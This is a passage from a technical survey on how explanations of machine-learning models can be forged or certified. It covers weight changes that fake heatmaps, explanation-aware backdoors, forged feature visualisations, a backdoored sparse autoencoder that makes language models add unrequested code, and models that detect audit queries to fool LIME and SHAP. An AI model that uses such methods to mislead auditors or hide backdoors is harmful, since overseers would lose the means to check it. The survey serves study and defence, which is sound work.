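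The simplest certificate covers the linear region around an input, where no ReLU switches and the gradient stays the same. A method by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Levine and colleagues, calculates how far the input can move in any direction before it leaves this region. For max(x₁, x₂), the nearest switch is the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.007 from (1.00, 1.01) and 2.8 from (1, 5). A large network has so many ReLUs that the nearest switch is likely to be very close. Noppel and Wressnegger stress that this guarantee covers only the gradient itself, not every explanation method.

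Levine and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. They make many noisy copies of the image and, on each copy, mark the pixels with the highest gradient scores. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it is marked. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the new distribution still overlaps heavily with the old one, so no pixel's final score can change very much.

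Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, ρ the largest change the attacker can make, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A pixel with score p is certain to stay ahead of a pixel with score q if:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ q

Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. If ρ is 0.3σ, the left side is 0.75 and the order is guaranteed. If ρ is 0.6σ, the left side drops to 0.53 and the order is no longer guaranteed.

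The same test gives a guaranteed overlap between the top K pixels before and after an attack. Suppose K = 100 and the 60th pixel passes the test against the 140th. If more than 40 of the original top 100 dropped out, at least one of them would be from the top 60. Only 39 pixels rank between 101 and 139, so at least one replacement would come from rank 140 or lower and would have overtaken that top-60 pixel. The test rules this out, so at least 60 of the original 100 must remain.

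These shares are estimates, so the certificate also has to allow for sampling error. With 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, one score would have to exceed the other by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead. Even then, only the version with yes-or-no marks gave a useful guarantee, while averaging the gradient values, as SmoothGrad does, did not.

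Levine and colleagues' ImageNet certificates cover a Euclidean distance of ρ = 0.03, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels, that is enough to change 58 of the 150,528 colour values by one level each. Ghorbani and colleagues let their attacker change every value by eight levels, a distance of about 12, which is 400 times as large. The certificates are valid, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the changes that nobody would notice. However, Levine and colleagues found that the defence held up against attacks much larger than those the certificates cover.

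The 2025 certificates by Anani and colleagues apply to single pixels. Each pixel counts as important if it ranks in the top K% of the heatmap and as unimportant otherwise. If it gets the same answer on more than a share τ of the noisy copies, that answer is certain to hold for all changes smaller than:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The software greys out pixels that don't reach the threshold, so a doctor can see which parts of the heatmap have a guarantee. The calculation used 100 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%.

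A radius of 0.10 still allows only about 650 colour values to change by one level, and almost no pixels could be certified for most gradient methods at full resolution. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, as did RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. These two also best balanced stability with highlighting the right part of the image. A hospital that wants certified heatmaps should probably start with one of them.

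Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier certificates depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too cautious. They propose a probabilistic guarantee, estimated from samples, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. The guarantee is useful against accidental changes, but a high probability of stability under random changes does not rule out a harmful change chosen by an attacker.

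*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies circuits, a different kind of explanation. A circuit is the set of internal components that a language model uses for a task. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits stay the same after up to 59 edits to the set of examples used to find them. This helps against an attacker who tampers with those examples but not one who alters a single input.

### When a stable explanation helps the attacker

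Suppose the hospital succeeds and every scan within distance δ of the original gets nearly the same heatmap. If an attacker then changes the diagnosis with an ordinary adversarial example within that distance, the heatmap will barely change. Zhang and colleagues had to add a term to their loss function to keep the explanation looking normal, but this attacker doesn't need one because the hospital's defence has the same effect.

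Noppel and Wressnegger show that the obvious repairs create new problems. If the hospital demanded stable explanations only for scans with the same predicted class, it would have no protection against a dual attack. Requiring the explanation to change noticeably whenever the class changes would expose the explanation-preserving attacker, but it would suit a dual attacker who only wants a different heatmap.

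The conflict disappears if the prediction is as stable as the explanation. Randomised smoothing can certify predictions too, if the network classifies many noisy copies of the scan and returns the most common answer. If σ = 0.15 and one class gets 90% of the votes, the formula that Anani and colleagues quote gives a radius of 0.19 for the prediction. Within 0.10 of such a scan, no attacker can change the class or the certified pixels. The hospital must then use the voting classifier for its diagnoses as well as its heatmaps, and accept slower and usually less accurate predictions.

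*FAME* (2026) instead looks for a formal explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class however the other features vary within a permitted range. For example, a lender might approve anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least £35,000. An applicant reports an income of £70,000 and debts of £10,000, and either figure could be wrong by up to £15,000. If both are wrong, the difference could be as little as £30,000, so approval is not guaranteed. If either figure is correct, the difference is at least £45,000, so income alone is a valid explanation, and so is debt alone.

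Such an explanation cannot completely hide an attack within the permitted range. If the attacker changed the class, the original input is also within that range but has a different class. The listed features guarantee the class throughout the range, so the attacker must have altered at least one of them. A clerk can use the list to decide which entries on a loan form to check, but it reveals nothing about a photograph in which the attacker changed every pixel slightly.

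Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer what they describe as the first provable defence against explanation-preserving attacks. It applies to classifiers that run a base model on many random subsets of a text's words and take a majority vote. A word's importance depends on how often the base model predicted the winning class from subsets containing that word.

Suppose there are 1,000 subsets, each with a fifth of the words, and 550 vote "harmless" and 450 vote "harmful". An attacker who wants the text classed as harmful changes one word. Only the 200 or so subsets that contain the word can change their votes, and at least 51 of them must switch to "harmful". The share of "harmful" votes among that word's subsets then rises by about 25 percentage points. A typical other word appears in only about 10 of the 51 subsets, so its share rises by about 5 points. So the attacker can't win the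 vote without making the altered word look more important.

Wang and Jia use this to guarantee that the explanation's top-ranked words include at least a certain number of the altered words. The guarantee is stronger when the explanation lists more words and weaker when the attacker can change more words. In a test on film reviews with a backdoor trigger, the five top-ranked words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the base model. The explanation adds less than half a second because it reuses the votes, but the classifier has to run the base model about 1,000 times for each text, and the certificates used 10,000 runs. A lender with an ordinary credit model would have to replace it with a voting one to get the guarantee.

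## How a weight change alters every explanation

The defences in the previous section limit what an applicant gains by doctoring her own form, but they do little against a supplier who controls the weights and can falsify the explanations for every application at once.

### What training leaves undetermined

The supplier is free to alter explanations because of the way models learn. A picture in Fashion-MNIST has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Most points in that space look like television static. Pictures of clothes occupy only a thin region, because neighbouring pixels on a shirt tend to brighten and darken together. Researchers call the region where real data lie the data manifold.

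Training determines how the output changes between real pictures, but not how it changes on a step away from the manifold, such as brightening a single pixel in the middle of a sleeve, because no training picture lies there. The gradient method measures the effect of these single-pixel steps, so most of the heatmap depends on behaviour that neither training nor an accuracy test checks.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, by Anders and colleagues, describes a bank whose credit model discriminates against women. The model's two features are gender (1 for men, −1 for women), with a weight of 0.9, and income (on a scale from 0 to 1), with a weight of 0.1. At the top income, a man scores 1.0 and a woman scores −0.8, which the model converts into approval probabilities of 73% and 31%. The gradient explanation is the list of weights, so a regulator would see at once that gender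 dominates.

To hide this, the bank adds the tax each applicant paid as a third feature. In the example everyone pays 40% of their income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add any multiple of that expression to the score without changing a single decision. It adds 1,000 times the expression:

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

= 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax

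The table shows the result for a man with an income of 1, who pays 0.4 in tax.

| | Gender | Income | Tax | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| **Weight × value** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Manipulated weights** | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | |
| **Weight × value** | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

Gender's share of the gradient, ignoring signs, drops from 90% to less than 0.1%. The explanation now attributes the score almost entirely to income and tax, though a woman with the same income still scores −0.8. A regulator could add up the contributions of income and tax and see that they nearly cancel, but this would be much harder to notice with 784 pixels than with three features.

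The trick needs a relationship that real data follow closely. If a man with the top income paid 41% in tax, his score would drop from 1.0 to −9.0, and the bank would refuse someone it meant to approve. The bank can leave itself a margin for error by using a smaller multiplier. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000, his score would drop only to 0.9, and gender would still make up just 6% of the gradient.

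### How closely a forgery can match its target

Anders and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for any classifier with a bounded gradient. Let D be the number of input features, d the number of dimensions of the data manifold, and r(x) the explanation that the attacker wants for input x. Then another classifier exists that gives the same output as the original everywhere on the manifold, and whose gradient explanation h(x) satisfies

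(1/D) × Σ (hᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

at every point of the manifold. The sum runs over all D features, and both explanations are on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

The proof of the bound separates the d directions that run along the manifold at each point from the D − d that lead away from it. The attacker can choose the gradient freely in the directions that lead away, and so can match the target exactly there. Along the manifold, the original outputs fix the gradient. Scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each one differs from its target by at most 1. The squared errors in those d directions therefore add up to at most d, and dividing by D gives the bound, d/D. The harder part of the proof is showing that a smooth function with these outputs and gradients exists even when the manifold is curved. Anders and colleagues extend the result to the gradient multiplied by the input and to one version of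 layer-wise relevance propagation.

The theorem assumes that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold, and it guarantees a close forgery only if d is much smaller than D. For the pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues estimated the manifold with 30 dimensions. That gives a worst-case bound of 30/784, or 0.038, which allows a typical error of about 0.2 per score, though an actual forgery may be much closer. For the credit model, d is 2 and D is 3, so the bound is almost useless, but the bank still succeeded by making the weights in the one free direction enormous.

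A proof that a manipulated model exists doesn't provide its weights, so Anders and colleagues found them for image networks by fine-tuning. Their loss was much like the one Dombrowski and colleagues used to manipulate inputs. One term keeps the outputs close to the original network's, and the other pulls the explanations towards a target, here a picture of the number 42. On test images, the forged heatmaps scored about 0.8 for structural similarity to the target (1 means identical). Accuracy fell by at most a quarter of a percentage point on handwritten digits and clothes, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. All three gradient-based explanation methods they tried showed the 42 for the same manipulated network.

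### Projecting the explanation onto the data

The same analysis suggests a defence. If the honest and manipulated models differ only in directions that lead away from the data manifold, the regulator can remove those directions from the explanation and keep the part along the manifold. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation.

In the credit example, the data lie on the plane where 0.4 × income − tax = 0. The vector n = (0, 0.4, −1) is perpendicular to that plane, and the projection removes whatever part of the weight vector w points along n:

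w − (w·n / n·n) × n

For the original weights, w·n is 0.04 and n·n is 1.16, so the projected explanation is about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the manipulated weights, w·n is 1,160.04, but the projected explanation is the same, so the regulator sees that gender dominates whichever model the bank submits.

The projection gives tax a little of the credit, although the original model didn't use tax. Income and tax always rise together in the data, so an explanation confined to the data can't show which of them the model uses. This would matter if using one were lawful and using the other were forbidden.

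Nobody has an equation for the manifold that photographs lie on, so the defender has to estimate it. For the digits and clothes, Anders and colleagues found each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are too unlike one another for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then reconstructs it. Changing the code moves the reconstruction in directions that approximate the manifold. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues expect it to be difficult and require a lot of computation for ImageNet.

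An attacker who knows about the projection can fine-tune the weights to falsify the projected explanation directly. When Anders and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST, the resulting explanations resembled the target 42 much less than they did without the projection. This held even when they more than doubled the coefficient on the explanation term in the loss.

A more skilful attacker might do better, because the theory requires the two models to agree everywhere on the manifold, while a test set checks only a limited number of points. Suppose the manipulated output ripples along the manifold with an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.01. No accuracy test would detect the ripple, but its slope reaches 0.63, enough to distort an explanation badly.

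The defender also needs data the attacker hasn't tampered with. If the bank supplied sample applications with made-up tax figures, the samples would fill all three dimensions instead of lying on a plane, and the projection would remove nothing.

### Fine-tuning full-size image networks

Heo and colleagues had shown a year earlier that fine-tuning can falsify the heatmaps of full-size ImageNet networks. They add an explanation penalty to the classification loss, and the choice of penalty determines what the false heatmaps look like. In what they call passive fooling, the heatmaps become uninformative. One penalty moves relevance into a frame around the edge of the image, with each side of the frame a seventh of the image's width. Another lowers the scores of the pixels that mattered most to the original network, and a third moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible.

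Active fooling makes the heatmaps point to the wrong object. Heo and colleagues assembled 1,300 composite images, each containing an African elephant and a fire truck, and fine-tuned the networks on 1,100 of them to swap the two classes' explanations. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded against the explanation method it was tuned for. The passive results come from 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The active results come from the remaining 200 composites and list the elephant's explanation first and the fire truck's second.

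| Attack | Method | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move relevance to the edge** | Grad-CAM | 89% | 97% | 82% |
| | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 88% | 83% | 27% |
| **Lower the top pixels** | Grad-CAM | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 96% | 62% | 54% |
| **Move the centre of mass** | Grad-CAM | 81% | 67% | 73% |
| | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 100% | 63% | 52% |
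| **Swap the two classes** | Grad-CAM | 1%, 70% | 76%, 88% | 4%, 0% |
| | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 95%, 95% | 34%, 32% | 0%, 0% |

The passive attacks worked on more than half the images in every case but one, while the swap almost never worked on DenseNet121. These percentages depend on the thresholds that Heo and colleagues chose for each attack by looking at how the heatmaps changed during fine-tuning. They suspect that the threshold for the swap was too strict for DenseNet121, since some of its heatmaps did change noticeably.

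Accuracy falls by about one point, rather than the roughly two mentioned earlier, when an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

A weight change could also alter what a network relies on, and the new heatmap would then be accurate. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 they had manipulated to lower the relevance of the pixels its original heatmap ranked highest. They disturbed pixels in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the class score fell. When they followed the original network's heatmap, the score fell almost identically in both networks, so the manipulated network still used much the same parts of the image. When they followed the forged heatmap, the score fell more slowly than when they disturbed pixels in random order.

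A developer may produce a forgery like this by accident. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that some training methods penalise any difference between the model's explanation and one that a person considers correct, such as a heatmap that highlights an animal and not the grass behind it. The developer wants the network to stop relying on the grass, but the penalty has the same form as the one Heo and colleagues used, and the network may still rely on the grass even when the heatmap highlights the animal.

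Attacks transferred between explanation methods as unevenly on ResNet-50 as on VGG19. An attack that moved Grad-CAM's relevance to the edge of the image also deceived layer-wise relevance propagation on fewer than 1% of images. The same attack on layer-wise relevance propagation deceived Grad-CAM on 42% and gradient explanations on 81%. Heo and colleagues attribute some of this transfer to the methods' shared use of gradients but do not explain the asymmetry.

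### Backdoors that only some inputs activate

A supplier may want the model to give false explanations only for certain inputs. With a backdoor, the supplier changes the weights once, and a customer who knows the trigger then needs to control only a single input to get a false explanation.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023), set out the objective behind the backdoors described earlier. They fine-tune an ordinary network on a mixture of normal images and images that carry the trigger. For each image x with label y and target explanation r(x), the loss is

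(1 − λ) × classification loss(x, y) + λ × d(h(x), r(x))

where d measures how far apart two explanations are. The attacker chooses the kind of backdoor through the labels and target explanations.

| Training images | Label | Target explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the trigger** | True class | Original network's explanation |
| **With the trigger, prediction-preserving attack** | True class | Map chosen by the attacker |
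| **With the trigger, dual attack** | Class chosen by the attacker | Map chosen by the attacker |
| **With the trigger, explanation-preserving attack** | Class chosen by the attacker | Original network's explanation of the same image without the trigger |

The images without the trigger keep the network behaving normally in routine tests. In the explanation-preserving attack, each doctored image gets its own plausible heatmap, so an analyst who compares many heatmaps will not see the same pattern in all of them.

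On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's class at least 99% of the time in both attacks that change the prediction. One network could also have four triggers, each producing its own false explanation. Plain gradient maps were the hardest to forge because they consist of scattered specks, which were difficult to turn into large solid shapes through fine-tuning.

A trigger can also restore the original explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe a network by Viering and colleagues whose altered weights falsify Grad-CAM explanations unless the input contains a particular pattern. This gives the developer a private way to see what the network is doing.

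These backdoors defeat tools that look for triggers in a heatmap. One such tool, SentiNet, cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto other images to see whether it changes their predictions. Noppel and colleagues found that the highlighted region overlapped with the trigger by 71% for an ordinary backdoor but by less than 1% for an explanation-preserving one. Another tool, Februus, replaces the highlighted region with generated content. It cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6%, but the explanation-preserving backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time because the trigger stayed in the image.

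### Why defences against hostile inputs fail

Methods that keep an explanation stable under small input changes do not ensure that it is accurate. The bank's manipulated credit model has the same gradient, (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), for every applicant, so its explanation meets the Lipschitz limit from the previous section with K = 0, the strictest value possible. Smoothing and averaging over noisy copies of the form both leave the explanation unchanged. A certificate would correctly guarantee that no change to the form can alter the false explanation.

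Adversarial training fails for a similar reason. Heo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples, then moved its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the edge of the image while continuing the adversarial training. Accuracy held steady on ordinary and adversarial images, so a buyer who tested the network's resistance to adversarial examples would have found nothing wrong. Heo and colleagues show examples of the false heatmaps but give no success rate for this network.

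An attacker who expects SmoothGrad may be able to manipulate its heatmaps while losing only two or three points of accuracy, at least on small photographs. Noppel and colleagues put SmoothGrad itself into the loss, and their backdoors worked as well as before. Accuracy on normal images was 89% to 90%, compared with 91.9% for the original network. SmoothGrad had looked more resistant in earlier work by Heo and colleagues, whose attack on VGG19 lost about 10 points on the lenient accuracy measure before the heatmaps looked convincingly false, but they had tuned that attack against the plain gradient.

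Noise doesn't reliably disable a trigger either. When Noppel and colleagues added random noise to the images, accuracy on normal images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations. The backdoor kept working until about 2.5 standard deviations, by which point the classifier was too inaccurate to be of much use.

Comparing several explanation methods is more promising, since backdoors, like input attacks, often fail to carry over from one method to another. Noppel and colleagues did tune a single network against plain gradients, Grad-CAM and a propagation method at once, though an attacker can't be sure which methods a regulator will use, and preparing for all of them would take a lot of computation. Black-box methods such as LIME aren't necessarily safe additions, since Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, show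 that altered models can falsify black-box explanations too. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence specifically against explanation-aware backdoors. The section on untrusted suppliers covers how to detect tampered models.

### Falsified pictures of what a unit detects

Weight changes can also falsify explanations of the model as a whole. Feature visualisation produces a picture of what one unit in a network responds to. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, an auditor concludes that the unit detects feathers. These synthetic pictures are very unlike photographs, so the attacker can change how the network responds to them without disturbing its behaviour on photographs.

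Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that does this. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They add a unit E, trained to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and combine the three into a new unit A. In effect, A computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. An auditor who visualises A sees a donut, although A responds to feathers in every real photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues falsified all the visualisations in the last layer of a network called Inception-V1, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

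Their other method adds units that stay at zero for natural images and become active only at the much higher activations that visualisation reaches. It made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost identical, with no change in accuracy. Both methods leave extra units in the network that an auditor could find by inspecting the architecture. The next section describes classifiers that detect the artificial inputs of LIME and SHAP in a similar way.

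Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, change only the weights. Their attacker knows roughly where the visualisation starts and chooses the picture q* where it should end. Fine-tuning reshapes the unit's activation along the route between them, so that the gradient at any point q on the route is

γ × (q* − q)

and always points at the chosen picture. If each step has size s, the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − sγ. With sγ = 0.1, half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. The proof covers only the simplest form of visualisation, but the attack also worked in experiments with the random shifts and rotations that practitioners usually add.

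The loss balances this goal against preserving the network's activations on real images. In one experiment, Bareeva and colleagues made a ResNet-50 unit for wolf spiders produce a picture of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. At a moderate setting, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the picture showed the dog's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the original composition. Prioritizing the forgery more strongly eventually ruined the network and also made the picture less like the target.

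Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and tried to replace the picture for "cat" with a goldfish. The smallest version lost 51 points of accuracy and matched the target poorly, while the largest lost 2 points and matched it closely. A larger network seems to have room to store the forged picture without disturbing the rest of the network.

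The most worrying example is a weapon detector built on a large CLIP model that someone has trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. Normally an auditor could visualise the model's internal feature for rifles, see that it counts towards "not a weapon", and discover the fault. After the attacker alters the weights, the visualisation shows a penguin. The feature still separates rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector recognises 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%.

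The auditor can catch this forgery by looking up the real photographs that activate the feature most strongly, which were still of rifles. But *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack, ProxPulse, that falsifies both the synthetic pictures and the selection of real photographs at the same time.

### Evidence from larger models

The CLIP example is some of the best evidence that these attacks work beyond older image classifiers. There is little research on newer models, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* describes the security of explanations for vision-language models as largely underexplored. For language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) studies a backdoored model trained to evade detectors that examine its internal activations, though the paper's own detector still caught it. None of these experiments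 used altered weights to forge attribution maps for a large language model, so Heo and colleagues' success rates can't be used to estimate how often that would work.

In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for explaining language models, and left the language model itself unchanged. The autoencoder's encoder turns the model's internal state into a list of features, most of them zero, which people can often interpret. Its decoder turns the list back into an internal state. Some users feed this reconstructed state back into the running model to strengthen or suppress a feature.

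The attack changes only the decoder. Suppose a feature has the value 2. The original decoder converts it into the state (2, 0), and the altered decoder converts it into (2, 1). Anyone who inspects the feature sees a 2 in both cases, but the language model continues from a different state. Checking the feature values for a given state can't reveal the difference.

Ahlers and colleagues tested this attack on three language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The altered decoder made the models add an unrequested line that printed "Hello World" to the programs they wrote. Another version did so only when the prompt began with a particular year. Success rates were high in many settings but varied by model and by the layer where the autoencoder was attached. The attacker needs write access only to the published autoencoder file, so a company that guards its model's weights could still be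 exposed through a free interpretability tool. A company that uses the autoencoder only to read features, and never feeds the reconstruction back into the model, avoids this attack.

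## When the operator controls what an auditor sees

A lender that runs its own credit model decides which model answers each query, which records the regulator receives and how each explanation is worded. Unlike the attackers in the earlier sections, it may not need to alter an input or a set of weights to mislead the regulator.

### Answering test queries differently

Volkswagen built cars that recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) cites the scandal as a warning to AI auditors. A lender can likewise behave well only during an audit if it can tell a regulator's test applications from real ones. LIME and Kernel SHAP make the tests easy to recognise, because both submit artificial inputs.

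Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combine a biased model f with a harmless model ψ:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants get their decisions from f, but LIME's and SHAP's queries mostly go to ψ, so they explain ψ. Neither method uses gradients, so the lender doesn't have to alter them, as the attacks in the previous section do.

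The test inputs differ from real applications because of how LIME and SHAP generate them. LIME adds random noise to every feature, so a test application might list 2.3 missed payments. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's features with values from a reference dataset, which can combine plausible values into an implausible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. To build a detector, Slack and colleagues generated many such inputs from their training data and trained an ordinary classifier to separate them from the real records.

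They tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS contains records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. On the first two datasets, the biased model used only race, and the harmless model used one invented feature unrelated to race. On German Credit, the biased model used only gender, and the harmless model used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced race or gender at the top of the explanation, and how often the combined model agreed with the biased one on real records.

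| Dataset | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Agreement rate, LIME attack | Agreement rate, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| **Communities and Crime** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| **German Credit** | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME let the operator keep the biased decision for every real record, but the attack on SHAP did not. On Communities and Crime, the combined model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of the real records, because the detector misclassified them as test inputs. If the harmless model agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, the detector must have misclassified about half of all the real records.

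SHAP also resisted the attack better when the harmless model relied on two invented features. Race then lost its rank as the most important feature for only 67% of the COMPAS records and 71% of the communities. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Slack and colleagues explain that this spreads the credit over several features when none stands out. An attack designed for LIME did not deceive SHAP, while attacks designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

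### Making test queries harder to recognise

The two-case formula also suggests that more realistic test applications would help, because the lender's system would send them to the biased model and the explanation would show the bias. Slack and colleagues did not try more realistic inputs, but they tried weaker detectors on COMPAS, which should have a similar effect. They graded each detector by its F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every test input and raises no false alarms. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector's score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

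Filling in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones makes SHAP's inputs more realistic. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, call the resulting scores "observational" Shapley values. Most of the standard SHAP software instead computes "interventional" values, which ignore correlations between features. Like the projection in the previous section, observational values require trustworthy data on real applicants and can credit a feature that the model never uses.

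Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score and leave the test inputs unchanged. They first repeated the COMPAS experiment before combining the scores, and got nearly identical results. The combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell more slowly than LIME's. LIME alone also held up until about 0.75 in their replication, so the gain is mostly the slower decline. They used detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one built for the combination.

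Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores to combine them is risky because a zero from either method makes the product zero. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed race's LIME score from −0.42 to 0. An attacker who does this can remove race from the combined explanation even if SHAP still detects it. A regulator who read the two lists side by side would at least see that they disagree.

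### Explaining a fairer model instead

A lender can also answer every query with its real model and lie only about the reasons. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". They build a simple substitute model that makes most of the same decisions as the real one but treats groups more equally. A lender could present this substitute as an explanation of its real model.

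Their substitute is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. A search program called LaundryML looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The error is the share of cases in which the list disagrees with the real model. Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. A larger β favours fairer-looking lists over accurate ones, and a larger λ favours shorter ones. After finding the best list, the program excludes one of its conditions and searches again. In the experiments it continued until it had 50 lists, and a dishonest company could choose the most convenient of them.

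A substitute can hide a lot of unfairness while disagreeing with the lender on only a few decisions. Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A substitute that approves 55 of those 60 men, the same 40 women and 5 other women halves the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 10. It still agrees with the lender on 190 of the 200 decisions, or 95%.

On census data, the real model predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. The rule list that Aïvodji and colleagues selected had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 91% of cases. On data about Florida defendants, the model's gap between racial groups was 17 points and the selected list's was 8, but the list agreed with the model on only 75% of cases. An auditor could detect that mismatch by comparing the list with the model's actual predictions.

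A company can avoid this problem by answering complaints one at a time. LaundryML fits a separate list to each complainant and the people most similar to them, and keeps only lists that give the complainant's actual result. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women in the census data who got the unfavourable prediction and whose group of similar people showed a noticeable gender gap. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list that showed no gap for every one of these women.

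Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured the trade-off between a substitute model's unfairness and its agreement with the real model on four datasets. Substitutes less than half as unfair as the real model still gave the same output in more than 92% of cases for the census data, 96% for a bank's marketing records, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit card defaults.

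In the 2021 experiments, an explanation tailored to one group of complainants usually worked about as well on people whose data the search had not used, so an auditor could not count on other cases to expose it. The explanations also often carried over to other models. One substitute that matched 95% of a neural network's predictions on the census data matched between 93% and 95% of the predictions of three other models. A lender could therefore update its model and keep the old false explanation.

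High agreement does not show that an explanation is honest. The 2021 study proposes calculating the range of unfairness among all the simple models that reach a given level of agreement. This range was wide for the census data and narrower for COMPAS. When it is wide, a company can choose how fair to look, so a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence of fairness.

### Choosing the reference data

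A cautious regulator may insist on computing the explanations itself, but SHAP compares each applicant with reference data that the regulator may have to get from the lender. In an example adapted from Laberge and colleagues, the regulator obtains the model's scores for all applicants and finds that women score lower than men. The lender replies that the gap comes from legitimate features such as income. To check, the regulator uses SHAP to compare women with men, averaging over many pairs so that the features' contributions add up to the gap. For privacy reasons, the lender sends complete records for only a sample of each group, and it deliberately chooses which men to include.

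Suppose the model gives everyone a score of 80 except low-earning women, who get 40. Half of the men and half of the women are low earners, so women average 60, which is 20 points below men. In both rows of the table, the operator samples women honestly.

| Men in the sample | Men's average score | Points due to gender | Points due to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half are low earners, as in the full data** | 80 | −20 | 0 |
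| **All are high earners** | 80 | −10 | −10 |

For each pair, SHAP averages the effect of gender at the woman's income and at the man's. Gender matters only at low incomes, so leaving out the low-earning men halves gender's contribution, and income appears to explain the rest. The regulator cannot detect this by comparing the sampled men's scores with the full list, because every man scores 80.

Real models rarely offer such a perfect opportunity, so Laberge and colleagues give each man j a weight ωⱼ and minimise

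s × Σ ωⱼφⱼ + λW

Here φⱼ is gender's contribution when man j is the reference, and s is +1 or −1, whichever makes the honest total positive. W measures how far the weighted men's scores are from those of all men. The lender then draws its sample using these weights, so every record it sends is genuine.

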